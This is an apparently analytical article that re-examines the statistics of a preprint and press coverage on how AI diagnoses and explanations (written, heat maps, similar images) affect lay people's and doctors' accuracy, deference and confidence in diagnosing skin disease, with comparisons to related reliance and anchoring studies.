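| Written explanation compared with prediction only | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | +5.1 | −2.4 to 12.6 | 0.183 |
| AI wrong | −6.2 | −13.7 to 1.3 | 0.108 |

Each direct comparison has a margin of error of about 7.5 points, larger than the difference it measures. The interaction combines the two differences into 11.3 points, while its margin of error is only about 10.3. This gives some support to the claim that when lay people read a written explanation, their accuracy depends more on whether the AI is right. The data don't separately establish that these explanations help more when the AI is right, or that they do more harm when it is wrong.

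The evidence that written explanations differ from the other aids is even weaker. The equivalent difference is 6.6 points compared with similar images and 9.7 points compared with heat maps. The preprint reports no test of these differences, but with a margin of error of about 10 points, both would be compatible with zero. Written explanations produced the largest loss in this sample, but the ranking might differ in another sample.

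If the groups were equal in size, about 78 people saw written explanations after answering alone, and they made about 156 judgments of images the AI got wrong. Their loss of 21.1 points would then be about 33 answers, compared with about 23 in the prediction-only group. The extra harm from written explanations would therefore be about ten answers, probably from a set of only about 14 different photographs.

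Xu and colleagues report a second test of the interaction, with p = 0.035, but it doesn't add much. It uses the same data, and its estimate is 4.8 points, less than half the 11.3 points from the main test, although they describe the two estimates as the same difference. Two p-values just above 0.03, among dozens of comparisons, are suggestive evidence. The result is plausible, but someone needs to repeat the experiment with more people and many more pictures that the AI gets wrong.

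### Whether vague explanations were more convincing

According to Zewe, lay people "found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic". The preprint has no measure of vagueness. The closest measure is the dermatologists' ratings of correctness and informativeness. Explanations that averaged below 3 out of 5 on either were classed as low quality, so that category mixes vague explanations with incorrect ones.

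Xu and colleagues mainly compared different types of explanation at the same level of quality. When the AI was right and the explanation was poor, written explanations raised accuracy 9.3 points more than similar images and 11.3 points more than heat maps. The p-values are 0.041 and 0.020 in the supplementary table but 0.011 and 0.002 in the main text, and Xu and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Among high-quality explanations, written ones had no significant advantage. Poor text therefore seems to have been more convincing than poor pictures. The claim in the press release is different and requires comparing poor text with good text.

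Adding up the terms of the statistical model gives that comparison. When the AI was right, low-quality written explanations raised accuracy by about 9.6 points more than high-quality ones. The preprint doesn't test this difference, but its standard errors imply an interval from roughly 1 to 19 points. This gives the press statement some support.

Another possible explanation is that some pictures were harder than others. The researchers assigned forms of help at random, but they couldn't do the same with the quality of the explanations, because it depended on the picture. If a melanoma has few visible signs, a language model has little to describe and may write a vague explanation. People are also more likely to misjudge that melanoma by themselves, so they have more to gain from a correct diagnosis. Poor explanations could therefore occur alongside large gains even if nobody found them convincing.

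When the AI was wrong, accuracy with low- and high-quality written explanations differed by only about 1 point. The only significant result for these images was that high-quality written explanations lowered accuracy by 12.0 points more than high-quality heat maps (p = 0.033). For low-quality explanations, the difference was 4.6 points (p = 0.393). This is weak evidence, because there were four comparisons and the significant p-value is not far below 0.05. But it raises the possibility that the most misleading text was a good description attached to a wrong diagnosis, rather than a vague one.

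### An accurate description of the wrong disease

Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V's output rarely included signs that were not in the picture. More often, it included criteria that were only partly present or hard to see. In one example, the classifier labelled a dysplastic nevus as melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation for the label cited the mole's symmetry, border and colour. One of the reasons given was "The shape of one half does not match the other half".

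That may well be true of the mole, because dysplastic nevi are typically asymmetrical, according to *Nevi and Melanoma in Children*. *Case Report* describes a 65-year-old woman whose melanoma and dysplastic nevus both met the first four ABCDE criteria.

The signs carry some information. *Melanoma Skin Cancer*, a review, reports that asymmetry has a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 72%, meaning that 57% of melanomas are asymmetrical, compared with 28% of other lesions. Seeing asymmetry therefore multiplies the odds of melanoma by 57 / 28, or about 2.0. The same calculation gives about 2.0 for an irregular border and 1.6 for varied colour.

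If the three signs were independent, together they would multiply the odds of melanoma by about 6.4. In the experiment, where half the images were melanomas, this would raise the probability of melanoma from 50% to 86%. If only one spot in 100 were a melanoma, the probability would rise from 1% to about 6%. Both results are too high, because the signs tend to occur together and partly repeat the same information. Three true statements can therefore sound almost conclusive even when cancer remains unlikely.

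The fifth criterion, evolution, has a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 90%, so it multiplies the odds by 8.4. Change over time is therefore stronger evidence than the other three signs combined. A person with a mole might know whether it has changed, but participants saw only a single photograph and could not tell.

For the dysplastic nevus, following the AI would probably lead to a visit to a doctor. The opposite mistake, labelling a melanoma as a nevus, is more dangerous. According to the same review, some types of melanoma, including nodular and amelanotic (unpigmented) ones, commonly lack the first four signs. If a classifier called such a melanoma a nevus, a language model could justify the label by accurately describing an even border and a single colour, which would give the reader less reason to see a doctor.

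### Confidence

The AI's help raised lay people's average confidence by only about 1.5 points. The rise was 1.9 points both with the prediction only and with written explanations, so the explanations did not add to people's confidence on average. Personal history mattered more, since people who had experience with skin disease were 6.7 points more confident than the others (p < 0.001), though they were no more accurate.

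Written explanations did affect how well confidence tracked accuracy. Xu and colleagues measured this with a correlation, r, which is positive when higher confidence goes with higher accuracy and zero when the two are unrelated. They compared written explanations with the other three forms of help using Fisher's test, which converts each correlation to ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) and checks whether the converted values differ by more than chance would explain. When the AI was wrong, the correlation was lower with written explanations (z = −3.788, p < 0.001). This is much stronger statistical evidence than the interaction test for accuracy provided.

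According to Zewe, people were more confident in their wrong answers when a language model helped them. That may be true, but the correlation between confidence and accuracy can also fall for other reasons. Suppose two people see the dysplastic nevus, and the AI classifies it as melanoma. With only the prediction, one keeps the correct answer and is 80% sure, while the other switches to melanoma and is 60% sure. With a written explanation, the first person keeps the correct answer, but the list of reasons lowers their confidence to 60%, and the second person remains 60% sure. Their confidence no longer indicates which of them is right, even though neither became more confident in a wrong answer.

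A correlation is also a limited measure of calibration, because it would not change if everyone's confidence were 20 points too high. Still, the practical implication for someone deciding whether to see a doctor is that feeling sure after reading an AI's explanation is a poor sign that the explanation was right.

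## Results for doctors and medical students

Without help, the primary care doctors put the correct diagnosis first for 11.5% of the photographs. With the AI's help, they did so for 33.0%, a rise of 21.5 percentage points. Their top-3 accuracy rose by 43.5 points, from 16.1% to 59.6%. Top-1 accuracy rose on all four main diseases, by 19.9 to 25.0 points (p < 0.001 for each). The figures for this experiment come from the preprint by Xu and colleagues, two of whom judged by hand whether each typed diagnosis matched the correct one.

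Naming a disease from one photograph is hard, so these doctors' low starting point does not mean they were careless. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) gave a very similar task to 459 primary care doctors and 389 dermatologists. On their eight main diseases, which include all four that Xu and colleagues used, the primary care doctors' unaided accuracy was 13% for top-1 and 17% for top-3. Even the dermatologists reached only 27% and 37%. The two experiments are not fully independent, since they share several authors and Groh's photographs were among the 16 collections that Xu and colleagues used.

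### Whether doctors did best without an explanation

According to Zewe, clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction". The top-1 gains fit that description, but the top-3 gains do not.

| Form of help | Gain in top-1 accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Gain in top-3 accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +25.8 | 16.8 to 34.9 | +45.0 | 35.2 to 54.8 |
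| Heat map | +21.6 | 12.7 to 30.5 | +48.8 | 39.2 to 58.4 |
| Similar images | +21.0 | 11.2 to 30.7 | +43.8 | 33.3 to 54.3 |
| Written explanation | +17.7 | 9.0 to 26.4 | +36.9 | 27.5 to 46.3 |

Every form of help raised accuracy, but the differences between them could easily be due to chance. Written explanations raised top-1 accuracy by 8.1 points less than the prediction alone did, with an interval from 20.7 points less to 4.4 more (p = 0.205 in the supplement, 0.268 in the main text). Top-3 accuracy was 3.8 points higher with heat maps than with the prediction alone (p = 0.587).

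The ranking also depends on where each group started. Before the doctors saw the AI's answer, the prediction-only group already scored 6.0 to 7.4 points lower than the other three on top-1 accuracy, after adjustment for age, experience and the other background factors. The explanations cannot have caused that gap, and a group that starts low by chance tends to show a larger gain.

Adding each group's starting difference to its gain shows where the groups finished. On top-1 accuracy, doctors with similar images finished about 3 points above the prediction-only group, those with heat maps about 2 points above, and those with written explanations about 1 point below. On top-3 accuracy, all three groups finished above the prediction-only group, by about 3 points with similar images, 11 with heat maps and 1 with written explanations. The prediction-only group improved most on one measure but did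 not finish with the highest accuracy on either.

The results don't settle whether explanations affect doctors' accuracy. The three groups with explanations gained an average of 20.1 points in top-1 accuracy, 5.7 points less than the prediction-only group. The preprint's variances imply a margin of error of about 10 points for that difference, so explanations could be reducing doctors' gains by 16 points or increasing them by nearly 5. Results for single diseases vary even more. Compared with the prediction alone, written explanations were 17.4 points worse for atopic dermatitis (p = 0.054) and 1.9 points better for cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (p = 0.832).

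In one comparison in the supplement, heat maps raised doctors' accuracy by 60.2 points more than written explanations did when the AI was right and the dermatologists had rated the explanation highly (interval 29.3 to 91.0, p < 0.001). If that is correct, good heat maps are extremely helpful to doctors. But the wide interval suggests that very few heat maps were rated highly, and the supplement's commentary reverses the direction of a related result from the same model. The finding needs to be replicated with many more good heat maps before anyone relies on it.

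### Accuracy when the AI was wrong

On images that the AI got wrong, doctors' top-1 accuracy changed by 0 to 2.1 points, depending on the form of help, and none of the changes was significant (p = 0.328 to 1.000). Lay people lost 14.6 to 21.1 points.

In the supplement, a coefficient of −0.349 means that doctors who saw only the AI's prediction gained about 35 percentage points more accuracy on cases the AI got right than on cases it got wrong. The accompanying text calls this a drop in performance, but the statistical model's outcome is the change in accuracy after the AI's help. The coefficient does not by itself show that doctors lost accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong.

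Xu and colleagues attribute this result to expertise, which they call a "cognitive firewall". Zewe reports Xu as saying that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against their training, and so catches bad explanations. Xu told Columbia DBMI that for a less experienced user, the explanation may become part of the evidence. This is a plausible account of how experts think, but it doesn't fit well with the accuracy figures. The doctors' first diagnosis was wrong almost nine times out of ten, so they rarely had a correct one to check the AI against.

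Accuracy also misses most of the ways in which a doctor can follow a wrong answer. Suppose a photograph shows cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, and the AI calls it atopic dermatitis. Four of the things a doctor might do are:

| First diagnosis | Diagnosis after seeing the AI's answer | Change in accuracy | Adopted the AI's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymphoma | Lymphoma | None | No |
| Lymphoma | Atopic dermatitis | Loss | Yes |
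| Psoriasis | Psoriasis | None | No |
| Psoriasis | Atopic dermatitis | None | Yes |

In the last row, the doctor replaces their own diagnosis with the AI's wrong one, as a deferential lay person would, but the accuracy score does not change because both diagnoses are wrong. This could not happen in the lay people's task, where switching to the AI's wrong answer always meant giving up the right one.

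The AI's errors can lower doctors' accuracy only on cases they initially diagnosed correctly. If doctors start with the correct diagnosis on 11.5% of the cases the AI gets wrong, copying all its errors would lower their accuracy on those AI-wrong cases by 11.5 points. Lay people's loss with written explanations corresponded to switching on about 30% of the images they had right, assuming they started at 70% accuracy. Doctors who switched equally often would lose about 3.5 points (11.5% × 30%).

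A loss of that size would be hard to detect within any one form of help. Roughly 20 to 25 doctors saw written explanations after answering alone, and the AI was wrong on two or three of each doctor's cases. At 11.5% accuracy, the whole group would have started with about six or seven correct diagnoses on those cases. The finding that fluent but mistaken explanations did not hurt doctors therefore depends on whether they kept those six or seven answers.

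All four groups together provide better evidence. Their estimates are all at or slightly above zero, so doctors who began with the right diagnosis probably kept it more often than lay people did, unless the doctors' initial accuracy on these images was well below 11.5%. But even firm evidence of this would apply only to the few cases where a doctor's first diagnosis was right.

Research on reliance on AI has run into the same difficulty. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, which does not directly show whether people relied on the AI appropriately. It also describes three schemes for classifying decisions by whether the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer were correct. When all three are wrong, one scheme counts the case as over-reliance, another leaves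 it out, and the third calls it "detrimental reliance". None of the schemes separates the doctor who stuck to psoriasis from the one who changed to atopic dermatitis. This is the distinction that matters for open-ended diagnosis, and in most of the doctors' cases where the AI was wrong, all three answers would be wrong.

### How often doctors adopt a wrong diagnosis

A more suitable measure appears in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which considers only decisions where the person's first answer differs from the AI's. Over-reliance is the share of AI-wrong cases in which the person then switches to the AI's answer:

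over-reliance = switches to the AI's wrong answer / AI-wrong cases with initial disagreement

Under-reliance is how often a person does not switch to the AI's answer when the AI is right. Both measures can be calculated for doctors and lay people, and neither depends on how often a person was right at the start.

Xu and colleagues do not report this figure for doctors in the preprint. They show photographs on which doctors followed the AI to a wrong diagnosis, so it happened at least sometimes. Their website recorded what every human-first doctor typed before and after seeing the AI's answer, and they have promised to share the study's results with other researchers. Counting the switches for each form of help would largely settle whether these doctors resisted the AI's errors or exchanged one wrong diagnosis for another.

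In an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues, doctors typed up to three diagnoses, and if the AI's suggestion differed, they could ignore it, add it to the list or put it first. When the suggestion was wrong, primary care doctors' top-1 accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.312), and they replaced a correct leading diagnosis in fewer than 2% of cases. By those two measures, they look as resilient as the doctors in the newer experiment, but they put the AI's wrong suggestion first 14% of the time when all three of their own diagnoses were wrong.

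Since the doctors' own lists missed the correct diagnosis about 83% of the time, that 14% amounts to nearly 12 in every 100 cases where the AI was wrong. The fall in accuracy accounts for only about one more. The change in accuracy would therefore have reflected only about a tenth of the times these doctors adopted the AI's error.

The count also gives some evidence that doctors are harder to mislead than lay people. The doctors' adoption rate of 14% is below the 21% of correct answers that lay people would have given up after seeing the prediction alone, if they started at 70%. The comparison is loose because Groh's doctors could add a suggestion lower on their list without committing to it, and they learned the correct diagnosis after each photograph, which let them judge how reliable the AI was. They also saw the suggestion without any written reasons, so the result doesn't show how doctors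 respond to a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer.

The dermatologists in Groh's study did the same task with much more training. They adopted the AI's wrong suggestion in 10% of the cases where their own diagnoses were all wrong, compared with 14% for primary care doctors. When the AI was wrong, their top-1 accuracy fell by the same 1.2 points. Specialist training therefore added little to whatever protection expertise gives against the AI's errors in this task.

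### Correct diagnoses that doctors passed over

On the four main diseases, the AI was right in 80% of the cases the doctors saw, so a doctor who always put its answer first would have scored 80%. The doctors scored 33%. Even if all their correct answers had come from cases where the AI was right, they would have put the correct diagnosis first in only 41% of those cases (33/80). In the other 59% or more, they ranked another diagnosis above the correct one shown on the screen.

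Doctors were more willing to include the AI's answer in their list than to rank it first. They ranked the correct diagnosis second or third for 4.6% of photographs before seeing the AI's answer and for 26.6% afterwards. This increase accounts for about half of the gain in top-3 accuracy. But by the same calculation as above (59.6 / 80), doctors left the correct diagnosis off the list in at least a quarter of the cases where the AI was right.

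Groh and colleagues found much the same. With an AI that was right 84% of the time, their primary care doctors reached about 31% top-1 accuracy. With one that was right 47% of the time, they reached 22%, less than half the accuracy they would have had by copying it. Doctors responded to the AI's quality, but only slightly given the large difference in accuracy. On photographs where both versions gave the same answer, they changed their list 61% of the time with the better one and 54% with the weaker one (p = 0.001).

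Doctors who rarely follow the AI will avoid its mistakes without having to recognise them, so the fair test of their judgement is whether they follow it more often when it is right. By a rough calculation from Groh's figures, when primary care doctors had got a case wrong, they moved the AI's answer to first place about a quarter of the time if it was right and 14% of the time if it was also wrong. They could therefore tell good suggestions from bad to some extent, but a general reluctance to put the AI's answer first explains much of their apparent resistance to errors.

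Some of this reluctance may be sensible. The experiment used similar numbers of rare and common diseases, but doctors form their habits in clinics where eczema is common and cutaneous T-cell lymphoma is rare. A doctor who lists eczema first and lymphoma second may be ranking them correctly for real patients, but in the experiment this was a top-1 error if the case was lymphoma. The results by disease are consistent with this explanation. In the prediction-only group, accuracy rose by 34.0 points for atopic dermatitis and by 21.2 points for the lymphoma, although the preprint does not test the difference.

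Screen layout can also affect accuracy. Groh and colleagues offered the three choices as buttons and reversed their order for half of the doctors. Moving the button for putting the AI's answer first from the top to the bottom lowered primary care doctors' aided top-1 accuracy by 7 points (p = 0.011). That drop is nearly as large as the 8.1-point gap between written explanations and the prediction alone, although button order is unrelated to medical knowledge or the quality of an explanation.

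The harm from a wrong first choice depends on what the doctor does next. A doctor who lists lymphoma second may still order the biopsy that finds it. In Groh's experiment, primary care doctors said they would refer 28% of patients to a dermatologist and 7% for a biopsy. Xu and colleagues also asked their doctors about referral, but the preprint doesn't report the answers. Those results matter because the accuracy figures might overstate the AI's benefit if it changed doctors' lists but not their referrals, or understate it if it prompted the right referrals.

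### What the medical students add

The 320 medical students did the same task as the doctors, so comparing them avoids the task differences that complicate comparisons with lay people. Xu and colleagues report that students relied on the AI more than doctors did, whether it was right or wrong.

The main statistical result concerns "deferential" participants, who were never right on a case that the AI got wrong. After adjustment for other factors, their share was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors (interval 0.4 to 13.0, p = 0.037), and 7.3 points higher among people who rated themselves less knowledgeable about skin disease (interval 2.2 to 12.4, p = 0.005). The difference between students and doctors is only just significant, and the data are compatible with a true difference of half a point.

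Low accuracy causes a problem here too, because a participant can fit this definition while ignoring the AI. If participants never looked at its answers, a doctor who is right 11.5% of the time would miss all of the two or three cases the AI got wrong about 74% of the time. A student who is right 8% of the time would miss all of theirs about 81% of the time. This 7-point gap is as large as the one in the preprint, but it comes entirely from the student knowing less dermatology. The statistical model adjusts for self-rated knowledge but not for how accurate people were without help, so this explanation can't be ruled out.

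In the same model, the deferential share did not fall steadily with years of medical experience, although Columbia DBMI says that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". Compared with people who had one to three years of experience, the share was 4.4 points lower among those with less than one year (p = 0.192), 16.4 points lower among those with 10 to 20 years (p = 0.024), and only 3.1 points lower among those with more than 20 (p = 0.796). The share fell by 4.4 points for each correct answer on a three-question reasoning test (p < 0.001), which was a more reliable predictor than being a doctor.

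Xu and colleagues also use the students' results to argue that the task itself did not favour one form of help, so expertise must explain why written explanations did the least for doctors and the most for lay people. This argument holds only if the difference is real, which the doctors' results do not establish.

Deferring more to the AI was not necessarily a disadvantage for the students. The AI was right about 80% of the time on a task that doctors got right 11.5% of the time, so a student who copied it would have scored higher than nearly everyone who relied on their own judgment. The student comparison is still the best evidence in the study that training changes how people use AI. To show that training protects people from the AI's errors, the researchers would need to compare how often students and doctors dropped their own diagnosis for a wrong one from the AI.

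### Doctors' confidence

Doctors' accuracy nearly tripled, but their confidence rose by just 1.8 points with the prediction alone, 2.4 with similar images, 2.8 with heat maps and 3.5 with written explanations. Xu and colleagues point out that only the last two increases are significant, but the increases do not differ significantly from that of the prediction-only group. Doctors who considered themselves more knowledgeable about skin disease were 13.7 points more confident than the others (p < 0.001). Their accuracy was an estimated 4.3 points higher, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.265).

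Written explanations seemed to improve the match between doctors' confidence and their accuracy. The correlation was 0.494 with written explanations and 0.084 without AI (p = 0.018 for the difference). When the AI was wrong, written explanations had weakened this match for lay people, but for doctors the match was stronger with them than with the other forms of help (p = 0.010). The result for top-3 accuracy was in the same direction (p = 0.059). Xu and colleagues suggest that doctors distrust text from a language model and therefore think harder about it, but they did not measure how hard participants thought.

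The evidence for better calibration is weaker than these p-values suggest. The significance levels reported for the two correlations imply that they come from about 26 doctors with written explanations and about 96 without AI. With 26 people, a correlation of 0.494 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.74. Repeating Fisher's test with those sample sizes gives a p-value of about 0.05, not 0.018. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the AI's prediction, because one set of answers had both and the other had neither. The result for cases where the AI was wrong avoids that problem, but it is based on only two or three photographs per doctor, and doctors would have got most of those wrong anyway.

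These group sizes also suggest that each point in the correlation is one doctor, with confidence and accuracy averaged over many photographs. If so, a high correlation means that more confident doctors tended to be more accurate, but not that any particular doctor could tell which of their own diagnoses were right. Someone deciding whether to send a patient for a biopsy needs to be able to tell this, and measuring that ability would require comparing each doctor's confidence on the photographs they got right with their confidence on the ones they got wrong.

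## Who deferred to the AI, and whether its answer should come first

Xu and colleagues studied deference within each group using the same label as in their comparison of doctors and medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they were never right on an image that the AI got wrong. Each person saw only two or three such images, so the label depends on very few answers. The study's figures in this section come from the preprint.

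### Whether deferential people were less skilled

Before they saw the AI's answers, deferential lay people were right on 65.8% of images and other lay people on 72.5%. After adjustment for age, trust in AI and other background factors, the gap was 8.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 11.4). Among doctors, the adjusted gap in top-1 accuracy was 19.4 points (interval 7.9 to 31.0), which is very large given that the average doctor scored 11.5%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead.

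The definition of deference could itself produce much of this pattern. As in the comparison with students, most doctors would count as deferential even if they ignored the AI, because they rarely get a case right. A lay person with average accuracy who ignored the AI would have only about a 9% chance (0.303²) of missing both images the AI got wrong, so the label seems to suit lay people better.

But a second problem affects lay people too. The two AI-wrong images are among the 12 that determine a person's starting accuracy. Someone who misjudges both at first already agrees with the AI, so they will probably keep those answers and be labelled deferential. The deferential group's starting accuracy would therefore be lower even if everyone were equally skilled.

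A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. It assumes that all lay people have the same ability, and that they are right on half of the AI-wrong images and 73.6% of the others, which gives the reported average of 69.7%. It also assumes that the AI's wrong answers lower their accuracy on AI-wrong images by 17 points, the average loss across the four forms of help, and that nobody who starts with the AI's wrong answer abandons it.

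| Lay people's accuracy before seeing the AI's answer | Deferential | Non-deferential | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in the preprint | 65.8% | 72.5% | 6.7 |
| Equal skill, and everyone is equally likely to follow the AI | 65.6% | 73.0% | 7.4 |
| Equal skill, but about a third always copy the AI and the rest ignore it | 67.0% | 72.5% | 5.5 |

If people instead started at about 70% on both kinds of image, the two calculated gaps would be about 7 and 4 points. So the definition could account for most or all of the lay people's gap. For doctors who are equally skilled and ignore the AI, the same calculation gives a gap of about 9 points, roughly half the gap the preprint reports. Some of the rest may be a real difference in knowledge, since doctors who know more dermatology are more likely to be right when the AI is wrong, whatever they think of the AI.

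A fairer test would compare people's starting accuracy only on images that the AI got right, because the label doesn't depend on those images. The researchers have the data to do this.

The "deferential" label does seem to identify people who followed the AI more. After seeing the AI's answers, deferential lay people were only 2.8 percentage points less accurate than the others (p = 0.083), or about a third of an image out of 12. But no deferential person was right on any image the AI got wrong, while every non-deferential person was right on at least one. To come so close overall, the deferential group must have averaged at least 0.67 more correct answers on the ten images the AI got right.

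People who deferred to the AI also gained more from it, improving by 9.3 points while the others improved by 3.8. In the doctors' experiment, the gains were 23.5 and 11.7 points. Deferential people were easier to mislead, but the AI was accurate enough that deferring still helped them overall.

Xu and colleagues found that, among lay people, the share who were deferential was 13.5 percentage points higher for those with experience of skin disease (p = 0.001). This group had also been more confident without being more accurate. The share rose by 2.8 percentage points with each extra point on a questionnaire about trust in AI (p < 0.001). Participants answered the questionnaire after judging the images, so working with an AI that was usually right may partly explain their trust. Among doctors, the share fell by 6.8 percentage points for each correct answer on the three-question reasoning test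 (p = 0.004).

The form of help made no clear difference to deference. Among lay people, the deferential share was largest with written explanations, 4.0 to 7.4 points above the other three forms after adjustment, but none of these differences was significant (p = 0.169 to 0.433). According to the preprint's main text, written explanations had the lowest share among doctors, but after adjustment the share was 5.3 points lower with heat maps. The differences among doctors could also be due to chance.

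### Showing the AI's answer before or after the person's own

People who see an answer before forming their own may stay too close to it, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. Xu and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing the human-first and AI-first groups.

The order made no measurable difference to final accuracy. Lay people in the human-first groups finished 0.5 points higher (interval −1.7 to 2.6, p = 0.650), and human-first doctors finished 2.0 points lower (interval −9.1 to 5.0, p = 0.572). These intervals rule out all but a small difference for lay people, but either order could still be several points better for doctors.

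The final answers are not quite comparable, because only the human-first groups could see the AI's answer at that point, but hiding it barely changed anyone's accuracy. When we compare the answers each group gave with the AI's diagnosis on the screen, human-first lay people were an estimated 0.7 points ahead of AI-first lay people, and human-first doctors were an estimated 0.2 points ahead of AI-first doctors.

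The evidence for anchoring comes from the deferential share. Among lay people, it was 8.4 points higher on average in the AI-first groups. The preprint describes this as not significant because no single form of help showed a significant difference (p = 0.067 to 0.170). However, all four adjusted differences are in the same direction and similar in size, from 7.4 to 9.9 points. Averaging them as four independent estimates gives about 9 points, with an interval from roughly 4 to 15. The evidence that the order affects lay people is therefore better than the separate tests suggest.

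The doctors' results are less certain. With written explanations, the share of deferential doctors was 19.0 points higher when the AI's answer came first, a difference of about four people in groups this small. After adjustment, the difference shrinks to 12.1 points (interval −4.4 to 28.6, p = 0.150), and the supplement reports no significant difference between the orders for any form of help. Averaged across all four forms, the difference is about 8 points (interval roughly −1 to 17).

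The data don't show that written explanations made anchoring worse. The effect of order was an estimated 12.3 points larger with written explanations than with the prediction alone, but the interval runs from about −11 to 36 (p = 0.306). Xu, however, told Columbia DBMI that written explanations shown first "produced particularly strong deference" among physicians.

The preprint's abstract goes further, saying that AI-first "led to worse outcomes when the AI was incorrect for both groups". The preprint's tables compare the two orders on overall accuracy and the deferential share, but not on accuracy when the AI was wrong. The journal abstract, which Stanford University reproduces, describes the results better, saying only that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

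If seeing the AI's answer first made people follow more of its mistakes without lowering their overall accuracy, it must also have made them accept more of its correct answers. The two effects roughly cancelled out in the lay people's experiment, where the AI was right on 10 of the 12 images. With a less accurate AI, people would have more mistakes to follow and fewer correct answers to accept, so having them answer first would probably give better results.

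### What the authors propose

Xu and colleagues recommend a human-first workflow for clinicians and call their results "clear evidence" for it. That is too strong, because final accuracy was equal whether the AI's answer came first or second, and the effect on doctors' deference was uncertain. The experiments did not test their other proposals, which are ideas for future systems.

For the public, the researchers suggest showing how uncertain the AI is about each case, presenting its answer as preliminary until a professional confirms it, or using similar images instead of written explanations. For clinicians, they suggest a short rationale in routine cases and more evidence when the clinician and the AI disagree, including features that conflict with the diagnosis. They would also adapt the software to each user. Someone who tends to defer to the AI might have to state their confidence before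 finalising a diagnosis. The software could also request a second human opinion whenever the AI substantially changed the user's first assessment.

### Experiments on committing to an answer first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) is the closest test with specialists. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars each examined 40 dog X-rays and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's estimates from the start. The other eight recorded their own findings first, then saw the estimates and could revise their answers.

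The AI gave a percentage for every finding and added a red triangle if the figure was 60% or more. AI-first radiologists reported 71% of the findings with a triangle, and human-first radiologists reported 65% (p = 0.07 on a one-sided test). The clearest sign of anchoring was at the 60% threshold. AI-first radiologists reported 20% of the findings that the AI rated just below it and 48% of those just above, compared with 25% and 40% for human-first radiologists. The AI's estimates for these two sets of findings were only a few points apart, so the larger jump among AI-first radiologists suggests that the triangle itself influenced them more.

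As in the dermatology study, the order made little difference to overall accuracy, which was 91% for AI-first and 90% for human-first. The AI alone reached 94%. On the findings that experts were most likely to agree about, the AI-first group was more accurate when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). These differences are small and, with 19 radiologists, uncertain, but they fit the idea that people rely more on the AI's advice, good or bad, when they see it first.

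Having radiologists answer before they saw the AI's estimates also had a drawback. After seeing the estimates, they changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, or 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. They were anchored too, but to their own first answers. If people almost never revise their answers, the AI can do little to mislead or help them.

Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, so the extra step did not take measurably more time. But the human-first radiologists liked the AI less, finding it useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group (p = 0.11). On a seven-point scale for whether it made them faster, they rated it 2.5, compared with 4.2 (p = 0.05). If a hospital introduced this workflow, its doctors might soon stop looking at the AI's answers.

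Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested human-first alongside other ways of making people think before they accept advice, which they call *cognitive forcing*. They showed photographs of meals to 199 lay people recruited online, who had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each meal and replace it with one that was low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, suggested replacements with explanations.

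In two ordinary designs, participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. In three cognitive forcing designs, they had to make a decision first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The results for choosing the high-carbohydrate ingredient were:

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
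| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled accuracy on questions where the AI was wrong (p < 0.001), though people still did much worse on these questions than those without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the table implies that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%. People who thought harder seem to have rejected more of the AI's advice, both good and bad.

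The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so committing to an answer first may help no more than a short delay does. However, the experiment was probably too small to detect a modest difference.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones. On average, they rated them only slightly lower for trust and preference, and those differences could be due to chance. But participants who liked and trusted a system more tended to be less accurate when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses between designs by asking users which one they prefer may therefore pick the one that misleads them most.

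### When the AI can see the doctor's answer

A more recent trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), gave 70 working clinicians written cases to diagnose. The clinician and a customised version of the language model GPT each assessed a case, and the model then summarised where they agreed and disagreed, with comments. In one workflow the AI gave its opinion first, and in the other it gave a second opinion after the clinician's.

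*From Tool to Teammate*, the trial's preprint, reports that clinicians scored higher with both workflows than with conventional reference sources, by 9.9 points when the AI went first (interval 4.7 to 15) and 6.8 points when it went second (interval 4.0 to 9.6). The 3.0-point difference between the two orders favoured AI-first but could be chance (p = 0.22). This is the third experiment with clinicians in which the order made no significant difference to overall performance.

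The AI in the trial also appears to have anchored on the clinician's answer, although the researchers had instructed it to reason independently. A skin classifier does not have this problem. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a later check of 58 cases, in which the AI's diagnoses fully overlapped with the clinician's three initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the clinician had gone first, but in only 3% when the AI had.

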